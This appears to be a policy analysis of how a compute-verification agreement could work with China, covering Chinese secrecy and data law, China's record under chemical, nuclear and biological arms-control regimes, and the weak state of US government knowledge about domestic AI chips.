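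The word "security" also has several meanings. Peng reports that NDA head Liu Liehong warned that concentrated computing power brings security challenges, then spoke of regional network failures, power outages and "extreme situations". These are mostly concerns about reliability, which is a weak reason to hide a site's chip count. Other security measures would conflict more directly with foreign access. The 2021 plan calls for systems that detect leaks of sensitive data, and the NDA official described ranges at the hubs for practicing cyberattack and defense.

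### Which laws could cover a compute register

Four sets of rules could stop a company from showing its records to foreigners:

| Rules | What they could cover | Who can permit disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021), on important and core data | Lists of sites, chips and owners, if a regulator classifies them this way | The Cyberspace Administration of China, for exports of important data |
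| Data Security Law, on foreign requests | Any data stored in China | The "competent authorities" |
| State Secrets Law (revised 2024) | Military sites, and possibly a full national register | The body that classified the information, or one above it |
| Critical information infrastructure regulations (2021) | Data centers and telecom networks that regulators designate as critical | Sector regulators, the cyberspace administration and the police |

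The Data Security Law ranks data by how much harm a leak or misuse could do. "Important data" needs extra protection, and "core data", which concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests, needs even more. Ministries and provinces draw up catalogues of important data for their own fields. Under rules from March 2024, a company needs an export security review for important data only if a regulator has told it, or announced publicly, that its data are important. A company's chip count may therefore not be treated as important data, though the terms of the 2025 census would still stop the company from passing on its census return.

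A separate article of the law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. Fines reach 5 million yuan in serious cases. The Personal Information Protection Law has the same rule for personal data. A US government inspector might count as a foreign enforcement official. An international technical body fits the wording less well, but a cautious company would ask for permission anyway.

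The State Secrets Law fits a compute register best. It covers matters of economic development, science and technology whose disclosure could harm national security or interests. The 2024 revision also requires agencies to safeguard data that become secret when combined. Shanghai's published list of 94 large facilities shows that officials do not treat every site's name as secret. A national list with chip counts, power supplies and owners could still qualify as a state secret, because an adversary could use it to choose targets. No public document shows whether officials have classified the existing registers.

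The rules on critical infrastructure affect equipment more than paperwork. Operators of this infrastructure must store important data in China, and outsiders need permission to probe their systems for weaknesses. Operators must also apply for a cybersecurity review when they buy network equipment that could affect national security. A foreign-built network tap beside the accelerators would probably raise all three issues.

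### Whether the government could lift the bar

The Chinese government could lift most of these restrictions. The article on foreign requests requires the authorities to handle them under the treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A compute treaty could therefore serve as standing permission. Agencies can also declassify secrets early or approve sharing them with foreigners.

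The State Council could do some of this by decree, because although its regulations cannot overrule a statute, some statutes already let officials grant approval. If a treaty conflicted with existing law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would have to ratify it. The committee is unlikely to reject something the Party leadership had already accepted, so the obstacle to the state's own declaration is political.

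The law is a much greater obstacle for individuals. Under China's criminal code, giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization normally carries five to ten years in prison. Especially serious cases carry ten years to life, or death if the harm is especially grave. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law extended the definition of espionage to other documents and data that bear on national security. An engineer who told an inspector about an undeclared cluster might not know whether its existence was secret. Staff interviews and whistleblower programs would need explicit legal immunity to work in China, and many employees might not trust that promise.

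### What providers must know about their users

Under the Cybersecurity Law, companies that provide internet access and several other online services must check each customer's real identity, and may not serve customers who refuse. This rule generally covers data center and cloud companies, which must also keep logs of network operations and security incidents for at least six months. If inspectors arrived within four months of the end of a 60-day training run, the provider should still have logs from the first day. The logs might show when an account connected, but the law does not require a record of the code that ran.

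Real-name rules identify the contracting customer, who may be a middleman. MIIT's node plan puts resellers in their own category, between companies that own machines and companies that sell finished services such as AI applications or cloud phones. Resellers and machine owners register with a service center, but a data center that rents chips to a reseller may know only the reseller's name. To identify the final user, officials would have to follow the contracts from one company to the next.

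The Cybersecurity Law requires providers to give technical support to the police and state security agencies, and the Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when those agencies seek data for national security or criminal cases. The agencies need internal approval, but not a court order. The National Intelligence Law adds a general duty for organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work.

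The Chinese state can therefore get a company's customer list when it wants one. But a ministry would have to send requests to thousands of providers and check their answers before it could declare the users of every large cluster.

### Supervision on the record

Published documents support several uses of compute data:

- Energy and industry officials use it to enforce electricity limits and decide where companies may build.
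- Scheduling operators use it to find capacity. Wang and Wu (2026), in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, quote Deng Qing of Pengcheng Laboratory, who calls the monitoring system "the eyes of the computing power network". She names distribution, workload and utilization as the data it needs.
- Telecom regulators are to use it for what MIIT's node plan calls management of the entire compute market. The plan explicitly describes this as regulation, but it is a design and does not prove that every node already works this way.

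Data center companies also watch their own customers' machines. *MIIT to Enhance Customer Data Security Protection of Internet Data Center* (2025) summarizes a circular in which the ministry asks them to detect abnormal use of storage and computing resources, unusual data traffic and unauthorized data exports. The stated purpose is to protect customers, but an alarm that detects a hacker could also detect a customer who suddenly starts a large training run. Of everything in the official plans, this is the closest to the monitoring an agreement would need. However, the summary does not mention companies sending every alarm to the ministry.

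The state is also a customer. In the 2021 plan, the agencies wanted the hubs to support "city data brains", systems that help local governments with economic monitoring, traffic and social governance. Hanso's two working examples are software that checks the hygiene of street vendors selling rice noodles in Changsha and government services in Qingyang that run on a DeepSeek model. Renting computing power for its own surveillance does not let a city see what other customers do with theirs.

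Other claims are inferences. Hanso suggests that the network's compute might support military operations, citing a Chinese military article about generative AI in combat, but the article does not show that the armed forces run such work on the network. There also seems to be no published case of officials using scheduling records to follow a company's research or identify a political critic, though they have the legal power to try and any such case might be kept secret.

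A planned data system could make such tracking easier. In the *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, three ministries propose identifiers for data, a scheme for verifying users' identities, and a single catalogue of public, corporate and personal data. Work on the catalogue would start in 2027 and finish by 2029. The scheme does not cover compute, but if officials later linked it to compute identifiers, they might be able to follow a user from a dataset to the machine that processed it.

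Official policy is to protect users' data as well as monitor how it is used. The 2021 plan supports methods for computing on data without revealing it, and the interconnection plan calls for privacy requirements in the rules of the compute market. The law also requires state agencies to keep confidential the personal and commercial information they learn in their work. These rules protect users against hackers, careless providers and competitors, but much less against the state, because agencies need not notify people when notice would interfere with their duties.

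### Systems that later served foreigners

China has opened domestic records to outsiders before. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, it built an online system through which hospitals report infectious diseases to the national center for disease control. This system helped doctors find the first human cases of H7N9 bird flu in 2013. China reported the cases to the World Health Organization, and Chinese scientists quickly shared the virus's genetic sequences. The arrangement failed in the COVID-19 outbreak. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that officials in Wuhan had kept early cases out of the national system. A domestic system can support good international reports, but those reports will lack whatever local officials leave out of the system.

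Audit records are an even closer parallel, because for years Chinese secrecy law kept American regulators from fully inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that could force those companies off American exchanges, and in August 2022 Beijing agreed to inspections. More than 30 staff from the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. In December the board announced that it had complete access for the first time. Its staff could read full audit files and interview employees, with view-only procedures for personal information and some other sensitive details.

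Two weeks before the August agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave commercial reasons, but many observers suspected from the timing that Beijing wanted to keep their files from the inspectors. Such exits are compatible with an audit agreement, which covers only companies that stay listed, but a compute agreement's register would be incomplete if a state could withdraw its most sensitive clusters.

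The government can also tighten access again. In April 2023 the Chinese academic database CNKI cut many foreign universities off from some of its collections, including statistical yearbooks. China stopped entering its most advanced supercomputers in the TOP500 ranking, then let LineShine take first place. This pattern counts against the claim that secrecy law makes disclosure impossible, and suggests that China would disclose when it had something to gain. Other governments would therefore need a treaty under which China would lose something by withholding data or withdrawing.

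### What an agreement would change inside China

Under a strict agreement, Chinese officials would have to collect information they do not routinely gather now, such as serial numbers, users' names, and the code and data behind large runs. Companies could hardly refuse requests that a treaty required. Officials could also use the records to enforce rules on domestic chips, favor one developer over another, or pressure a company for unrelated reasons.

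How many users this affected would depend on the limit. Take accelerators that peak at 1 PFLOPS, run at 40 percent of that speed and rent for 150 yuan a day, as in the earlier examples:

| Training run | Accelerator-days | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | 290 | About 43,000 yuan |
| 10^25 operations | 290,000 | About 43 million yuan |

A university group using eight accelerators could reach the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10^22 operations in 36 days. It would then have to reveal its code and training data to the state and to foreign inspectors. With a reporting threshold of 10^25 operations, the agreement would affect only customers who can afford tens of millions of yuan for one run. The higher threshold therefore protects privacy much better, as long as officials do not collect details about smaller users to look for runs split up to stay below the threshold.

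If owners of smuggled or unapproved foreign chips registered them, Beijing could penalize them for buying foreign hardware, and Washington could use the serial numbers to find the suppliers. Many owners would therefore leave their chips unregistered. An amnesty for chips declared by a set date would make the register more complete, but it would also reward people who had broken American export controls, and the United States might refuse to give up the evidence.

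Inspections could loosen the state's hold on companies in one respect. An official who wanted to protect a favored developer's unregistered cluster would have to hide it from foreign inspectors as well as other Chinese agencies. But the central government would still decide who entered the country and which companies could cooperate. It could also cite users' privacy to refuse access, even though its own agencies had the same data.

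The treaty could limit how much data leaves China. A ministry could hold the customers' names and send only chip totals and power readings abroad. Inspectors could view a sample of the full records on site without taking copies, much as the audit inspectors did with personal information. These limits would protect customers from foreign governments but do little to protect them from Chinese agencies, which could still demand the full records under domestic law and keep them after the agreement ended.

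## China's declarations and inspections under weapons treaties

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, China already gives an international body lists of private industrial sites and lets that body's inspectors in to check them. The Chinese office that handles the daily work belongs to MIIT, the ministry behind the China Computing Power Platform. China discloses far less about nuclear weapons, and the treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors. How China would probably act under a compute agreement depends partly on which of these regimes the agreement would resemble.

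Most of the evidence comes from interested parties. Chinese ministries publish most of the compliance figures, and the US State Department makes most of the accusations. The treaty bodies' documents are more neutral but cover less.

### Chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, members must declare civilian plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects some of these plants. Chemicals on Schedule 1, such as nerve agents, have almost no use outside weapons, while those on Schedules 2 and 3 have more industrial uses. The treaty also covers ordinary chemical factories above a certain size.

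These duties are binding and have deadlines. A state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes must declare its planned production at least 90 days before the year begins, according to an OPCW note (2026). Chinese officials therefore have experience of declaring a sensitive activity before it starts, as the MIRI draft would require states to do for large training runs.

China has more declared chemical plants than any other member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) lists 1,450 plant sites in the declaration for 2022. Of these, 1,390 were large enough for inspection, about 28 percent of the world total. The NDA's platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities at the end of 2025, so a list of China's larger data centers might not be much longer than the list of chemical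 plants.

The administrative system is also close to what the compute proposals expect of a host state. Seventeen government bodies coordinate the work in Beijing. Provinces have their own offices, and so do cities and counties with large chemical industries. Companies' data reach MIIT's office through an online declaration system.

By April 2023, the OPCW had carried out 621 inspections in China, including 475 of industry and 146 concerning chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned there. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, gives a total of 701 by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. No other OPCW member has hosted as many. China's foreign ministry claims that every inspection up to 2023 confirmed the country's compliance.

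Any single plant still has little chance of a visit. The two totals imply 33 industry inspections in about 20 months, or 20 a year. At that rate, inspectors would need about 70 years to visit all 1,390 sites once. They go more often to plants that handle more dangerous chemicals, so the frequency varies widely between plants. A compute agreement that banned training runs above 10^24 operations could not rely on such rare visits, because 10,000 modern accelerators can reach that limit in three days.

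Routine inspections also check only what a state has declared. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection elsewhere in another member's territory, but no member has done so. China's long record of successful inspections is therefore good evidence that its declarations are correct, but much weaker evidence that they are complete.

### Military laboratories and old weapons factories

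China has also opened a military site to OPCW staff, who made a technical visit in June 2019 to its one small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals. The facility belongs to the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the armed forces' Academy of Military Sciences. China has also declared its program for protection against chemical weapons every year since 2002.

The convention also required members to declare their former weapons factories. Fourteen states declared 97 factories, according to the United Nations, and by the end of 2018 they had destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful uses. China was one of the fourteen, but the UN total does not show how many of the 97 were Chinese. States gave up little by declaring factories they no longer wanted, so listing a working AI cluster would be a bigger concession.

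The United States doubts that China has disclosed everything. The Washington Times (2025) reported a State Department finding that China appeared to be violating the convention through research on drug-based agents and toxins with both civilian and military uses. Inspections of chemical factories can't settle this, because such research could take place in laboratories that make too little of a listed chemical to appear in a declaration.

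China voted against the OPCW's budget for five years in a row from 2018 because the budget pays for work to identify who used chemical weapons in Syria. China argues that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not authorize the OPCW to set up the team that does this work. It has not objected to routine inspections in the same way, although it wants them spread more evenly between countries and wants no extra burden on industry. China might react similarly to a compute agreement, accepting inspectors who count chips but resisting a body that could publicly name a violator.

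### The weapons Japan abandoned in China

Japanese troops buried or abandoned large numbers of chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War. People have found them at more than 120 locations in 18 provinces and regions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Japan supplies the money, experts and equipment to destroy the weapons, China cooperates, and the OPCW verifies the destruction through on-site inspectors, recording equipment and documents (OPCW, 2017).

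The operation has been long and intrusive. China had filed 59 declarations about the weapons by April 2023. In September 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported over 127,000 declared items, more than 105,000 of them destroyed, and 168 inspections. Japan has missed four deadlines for finishing the destruction.

China's main complaint in the white paper is that Japan has failed to provide full and accurate information on where its troops left the weapons. As the injured party, Beijing recognizes that a partial declaration is not enough. Other states would similarly worry that China had left chips out of its declaration.

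The operation to destroy the chemical weapons Japan abandoned in China shows that China can work with foreign staff and inspectors on its territory for decades. It is weaker evidence of how China would treat its own secrets, because China benefits from every inspection and Japan pays for the destruction.

### Nuclear plants that China offers for inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, including China. Other members must place all their nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. The five have signed voluntary-offer agreements instead. Law.asia's *Voluntary offer, formulation of terms under IAEA safeguards* explains that the state offers some of its civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which of them to safeguard.

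China was the last of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to offer to open some of its nuclear plants to international inspection. It announced the offer at the IAEA's general conference in 1985, surprising other delegates, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The resulting agreement took effect in September 1989, according to the IAEA.

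According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China has offered 30 facilities for IAEA safeguards, including power reactors, research reactors and a uranium enrichment plant. But in 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at only two sites in China, a power reactor and an enrichment plant, according to IAEA data cited in Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear policy (2026).

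The IAEA selects the facilities, so the small number in China isn't evidence that China turned inspectors away. The agency chose only one facility in the United States, one in Russia, and three each in France and Britain. It has little reason to spend much on proving that states with legal nuclear arsenals are not diverting civilian material. Nuclear Engineering International reports the IAEA's 2024 conclusion that, in all five states, material at the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or the state had withdrawn it as the agreements allow.

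That last clause would be a serious weakness in a compute agreement. If China could choose which data centers to offer and later withdraw them, inspectors could verify every chip they saw without learning how many chips the country had.

China has also signed an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information, and in March 2002 it became the first of the five to bring one into force. In non-nuclear states, the protocol also provides for "complementary access", which lets inspectors visit places beyond declared facilities to look for undeclared activity and is the part most useful for finding hidden sites. The American protocol has similar provisions, the French and British ones have limited versions, and the Chinese and Russian ones have none.

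### The plutonium reports that stopped

The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* lists China among the nine states that adopted guidelines in 1997 for managing plutonium, which reactors produce and which can fuel power stations or bombs. Each state committed voluntarily to report its civilian stock every year.

China reported 13.8 kilograms of separated civilian plutonium for the end of 2010, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*. The total had risen to 40.9 kilograms by the end of 2016. As of March 2, 2026, China had not submitted any of its reports for 2017 through 2024, according to the panel's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The United States skipped its report for 2023 but included some of the missing data in its next report.

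The amount of plutonium China last declared was tiny compared with its military stock, which the panel estimates at 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.6. Future amounts could be much larger. The Pentagon assesses that two fast reactors China has been building at Xiapu would restore its ability to make weapons-grade plutonium. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, analysts generally believe China is not currently producing material for weapons. China may have stopped reporting because the figures were about to become more revealing, but the timing alone can't prove this.

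China's reporting of its civilian plutonium is a worrying precedent for compute agreements. Civilian plutonium, like an AI data center, has commercial uses and possible military ones. China disclosed its stock while it was small, then stopped without breaking any treaty. A voluntary exchange of data center registers could end the same way.

### Warheads and missile launches

No treaty requires China to declare its nuclear warheads, and it does not publish their types or number. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. Britain doesn't publish the size of its operational stockpile either, but the European Union and the United States have criticized China for expanding its arsenal so fast in secret.

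China shares some strategic information. In 2009, it signed an agreement with Russia to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and in 2020 the two countries extended it for ten years. China also notified the United States and other countries before it test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. These notices reduce the risk that another country will mistake a test for an attack, without revealing where China keeps its missiles.

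### The test-ban dispute

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it. Neither has the United States, and the treaty can't take effect until both do. A global network of monitoring stations already operates, and China has agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory. It has built all but one of the stations. The treaty's preparatory organization has certified six of them and began certifying two more in October 2025. China is also the organization's second-largest funder.

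In 2020, the US State Department accused China of hiding test data by blocking sensors that belong to the network, according to The Washington Times (2020). *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian had replied to American charges that April by affirming China's commitment to the treaty.

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, made a more serious accusation, claiming that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020. He also accused the Chinese military of "decoupling", which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that another American official gave details later that month, saying that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude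 2.75 event at the Lop Nur test site that looked more like an explosion than an earthquake.

The test-ban organization did not confirm this. Its head, Rob Floyd, said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. But he also said that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). DiNanno spoke of Chinese preparations for tests in the hundreds of tons, so a test could have gone undetected.

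China calls the accusation unfounded and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The public evidence does not establish whether the accusation is true. The American government does have a motive to make it, since President Trump had called in 2025 for new tests. The government's claims about Chinese testing have also varied. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that in 2019 the State Department alleged only that China had "probably" conducted weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. The Biden administration left out some of the earlier allegations, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

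An on-site inspection might resolve the dispute, but the treaty allows one only after it takes effect. American officials say that China also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its own test site in Nevada. If China had accepted them, it would now have better evidence to support its denial. Under a compute agreement, an honest state accused of a violation too small for outsiders to detect would also struggle to clear itself without giving them access.

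### Biological returns that nobody inspects

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Instead, since the late 1980s, its members have exchanged annual confidence-building reports on subjects including high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programs. The reports are a political commitment, so a state that leaves something out does not automatically break the treaty.

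The main dispute about China's disclosures is whether it once had an offensive biological weapons program. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* records China's position that it has never had an active biological weapons program. According to The Washington Times (2022), the State Department asserted in its 2022 compliance report that China had done offensive work until 1987, three years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, and had not fully disclosed it.

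The department is also concerned about current research, including military work on marine toxins. Such work can serve defensive or medical purposes, and without inspections neither government can prove what it is for.

Talks have not helped much. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Chinese officials missed a video meeting about these concerns, citing technical problems. It was the first time in four years that the two sides had not met on the subject, and China declined again the following year.

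China nevertheless supports a stronger treaty, and in a 2025 statement at the United Nations it called for negotiations on a legally binding verification protocol. This fits its general preference for formal treaties over voluntary disclosure. China also risks little by taking this position while no such protocol is close to adoption. The United States rejected a draft in 2001, so China has not had to show how much access it would accept.

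### Whether binding duties explain the record

| What other states want to know | Duty on China | What it concerns | China's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Binding | Civilian industry | 1,450 sites declared for 2022; 508 inspections of civilian industry by the end of 2024 |
| Defensive chemical laboratory | Binding | Military research | Declared; OPCW visit in 2019 |
| Japan's abandoned weapons | Binding | Old munitions of another state | 59 declarations by April 2023; 168 inspections by September 2024 |
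| Civilian nuclear plants | Binding agreement, but China chooses what to offer | Civilian industry | 30 facilities offered; safeguards applied at two in 2024 |
| Civilian plutonium | Voluntary | Civilian industry with strategic uses | No reports for 2017–2024 |
| Warhead numbers | None | Strategic forces | Never published |
| Missile launches | Binding agreement with Russia | Strategic forces | Agreement signed in 2009 and extended in 2020; others also notified in 2024 |
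| Nuclear tests | Treaty signed but not in force | Strategic forces | Six of 11 stations certified; alleged test in 2020 |
| Biological research | Political commitment | Civilian and military laboratories | United States alleges omissions; no inspections |

China seems to comply more readily when a duty is binding, reciprocal and industrial than when it concerns strategic forces. Its record on the chemical industry and on warhead numbers fits this pattern, but the two cases differ in all three respects, so comparing them can't show which of the three matters.

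Three examples suggest that China's cooperation depends more on whether a duty is binding and reciprocal than on whether a site is civilian. China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium, which it had done voluntarily. It let the OPCW into its defensive chemical laboratory, a military site, under a binding duty. It also agreed to give notice of strategic missile launches when Russia accepted the same obligation.

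There are only a few such cases, however, and China chose which duties to accept. It may honor binding commitments because it signs only those it finds acceptable. If so, it would refuse to sign a treaty that required it to disclose warhead numbers. The record is therefore better evidence of what China would do after signing a compute agreement than of whether it would sign one.

Compliance is also easier to see in some regimes than in others. The OPCW publishes counts of its inspections, while nobody inspects biological laboratories. China's record could look better on chemical weapons partly because inspections let it demonstrate compliance.

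### China's case that the weaker side has more to lose

Chinese officials argue that equal transparency would be less safe for states with smaller arsenals. If an attacker could locate all of a state's warheads and destroy 90 percent of them, a state with 600 would have 60 left to retaliate with, while a state with 4,000 would have 400. Missile defenses might then stop most of the 60. The smaller state therefore depends much more on keeping its enemy unsure of what it has and where.

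Based on its security position, China's foreign ministry considers it neither fair nor realistic to ask China to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia while their arsenals are far larger than China's. It also concludes that transparency should be voluntary and begin with intentions, so it presents China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical form of openness. In a separate paper from April 2026, the ministry supports "equal" transparency measures among nuclear states, but again only voluntary ones.

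The argument about vulnerability is reasonable, but it explains secrecy about missile locations much better than secrecy about how much civilian plutonium China holds. A promise about intentions also can't replace information about capabilities, because a government can change its intentions faster than it can build missiles.

If China is secretive because its arsenal is weak, it should become more open as the arsenal grows. *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites a similar argument by Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University. He thinks China may soon feel secure enough to discuss measures that reduce nuclear risks, which it has tended to see as a threat to its ability to retaliate. The evidence so far is mixed. As its arsenal grew from about 200 warheads to more than 600, according to American officials,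 China gave notice of its 2024 missile test and displayed new weapons at a parade in 2025, but it also stopped reporting its plutonium.

Only part of this reasoning applies to compute. China is behind the United States in AI chips, and a detailed list of its clusters could expose them to sabotage or reveal smuggled hardware. But AI chips are not a retaliatory force that has to survive a first strike, and large data centers are hard to hide. China would therefore have a better case for keeping a site's exact layout secret than for hiding its existence or approximate capacity.

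### Where AI data centers fit

Ordinary data centers are most like chemical plants. There are many of both, companies run them for profit, and few do anything that an agreement would forbid. MIIT has experience with both. If the United States accepted the same binding duties, China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a fair reason to expect it to provide a usable list of commercial data centers and regular access to them.

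The largest training clusters are closer to civilian plutonium, because they are commercially owned but both governments regard what they produce as important to national power. China might declare such clusters while it believed the declarations revealed little, and become more reluctant as the clusters grew. Military clusters would be more sensitive still. China has accepted visits to the military chemical laboratory, but that laboratory does permitted defensive research and is not central to China's military strength.

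A compute agreement would probably have to cover all three kinds of site, so China might comply well with the rules for most data centers but poorly with the rules that matter most. The chemical convention defines in advance which plants a state must declare, while China's nuclear safeguards agreement lets it choose. A compute agreement could reduce the risk of poor compliance by requiring China to declare every site above a fixed size and not allowing it to withdraw any, because China has complied best with this kind of duty.

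Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that states might be willing to disclose the locations of their data centers. He notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The Soviet example is less encouraging for China, which has not accepted comparable inspections of its nuclear forces.

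Baker's advice to start with an incomplete verification system conflicts with China's position on nuclear disarmament. China's foreign ministry opposes developing verification measures separately from a specific treaty and opposes a universal template for them. If Beijing took the same view of AI, it might support research and expert talks but refuse inspections until governments had agreed on limits.

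### How the comparison can mislead

The main difference between chemical plants and data centers is that a chemical company knows what it makes, while a data center may rent its machines to hundreds of customers. The company that signs the declaration could therefore be unaware of a forbidden training run in its own building. Private ownership is a less important difference, since many chemical plants are private too.

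Past activity is also easier to trace in a chemical plant than in a data center. Inspectors can sample the contents of tanks and pipes, and NTI's *China Chemical Overview* notes that designated Chinese laboratories help the OPCW analyze samples from its inspections. An accelerator keeps no comparable trace of the jobs it has run, so inspectors would have to rely on records or on equipment they had installed beforehand.

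A change of use is also harder to spot in a computing cluster than in a chemical plant. Converting a plant normally means altering pipes, vessels or safety systems, but an operator can switch a cluster from inference to training by loading different software.

Nuclear verification has had trouble with undeclared sites even though nuclear facilities are large and specialized. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems. Under an earlier IAEA system, however, inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. A compute agreement modeled on China's existing safeguards would have the same weakness, and AI chips are easier to hide than reactors.

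Finally, the stock of chips changes much faster than the stock of chemical plants or reactors. If China made yearly declarations, an accurate one from September 2025 would have covered only about 40 percent of the AI capacity MIIT counted a year later.

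## How Chinese and American compute differ in visibility

The United States would have to file a declaration under the same agreement, and its government is poorly prepared to write one. China's government probably knows more about the compute on its own soil than the US government does, though outsiders can clearly find out more about American compute. People often call American compute transparent and Chinese compute opaque without separating what each government knows from what outsiders can find out.

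| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What the government knows about compute at home | Locations, owners and power use of most large sites. The last known chip census asked for figures as of March 31, 2025 | No known register of chips. Useful records are scattered among counties, states, utilities and companies |
| What outsiders can see | Totals by province, and large sites in satellite images. Chips, owners and users are often guesses | Many of the largest sites, with permits and company statements to check them against. Users are often secret |

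### What Washington knows about compute at home

No federal agency appears to keep a national register of AI chips. A company needs a license to export advanced chips to some countries but not to install them in the United States, so export records are little help in tracking chips that stay in the country. Information about chips abroad is also incomplete. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich said the export control agency was looking for a needle in a haystack because it had no baseline of where data centers and chips were.

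The US government came closest to a register of data centers under Executive Order 14110. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order before the department had finished the rule. The order's threshold of about 100,000 H100s would also have excluded most data centers.

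A separate Commerce proposal from January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models. It does not seem to have taken effect. ChinaTalk was still calling for a "Know Your Customer" scheme in April 2026, and ServerNews reports a similar request from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank.

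The Biden administration also tried to attach reporting requirements to chip exports. Its "diffusion rule" of January 2025 allowed trusted companies to build large data centers in most countries if they accounted for their chips twice a year and accepted on-site inspections. Shipments below about 1,700 H100-equivalents needed only a notification. Under the rule, Washington would have known more about Microsoft's chips in the United Arab Emirates than about the company's chips in Virginia. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

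State laws on frontier AI do not fill the gap in reporting on compute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It regulates companies that train models rather than companies that own data centers, and it does not require anyone to list their chips.

Energy statistics could help reveal large clusters, since each one needs a power supply. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But when it ordered miners to report their electricity use in early 2024, a trade group and a mining company sued, and the agency dropped the emergency survey within weeks. AI companies could bring similar lawsuits if the federal government ordered them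 to report without a clear legal basis.

The US government could learn about most American AI computing capacity from the internal records of five companies, if they cooperated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, though some of their chips are abroad.

### What outsiders can see in the United States

Outsiders can often learn more about a large American data center from public records than the federal government has ever asked its owner to report. Epoch AI has turned these records into an open dataset, which started with 13 American sites in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By late 2026 the dataset covered 96 sites around the world, most of them American, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment.

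Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers estimate the size of a site:

1. They find it through news reports, company announcements or satellite images. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.
2. They count the cooling units and fans and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so this gives an estimate of the site's computing power supply.
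3. They work out which chips the owner could have bought by then, and divide the power by what each chip and its share of the server needs.
4. They compare the result with permits, company statements and other records.

The last step is much easier in the United States. Backup generators burn diesel, so owners normally need an air quality permit that lists their number and size. Building permits, tax agreements and grid operators' notices of new demand provide further checks. Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists an Environmental Protection Agency registry of facilities, along with California's air permits, generator registrations and energy filings. Epoch's model estimated the cooling capacity of a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

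Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates what chips each company owns by dividing chipmakers' reported sales among buyers, using earnings statements and analysts' estimates. It does not show where the chips are kept, and sales can be recorded weeks or months before the chips are installed.

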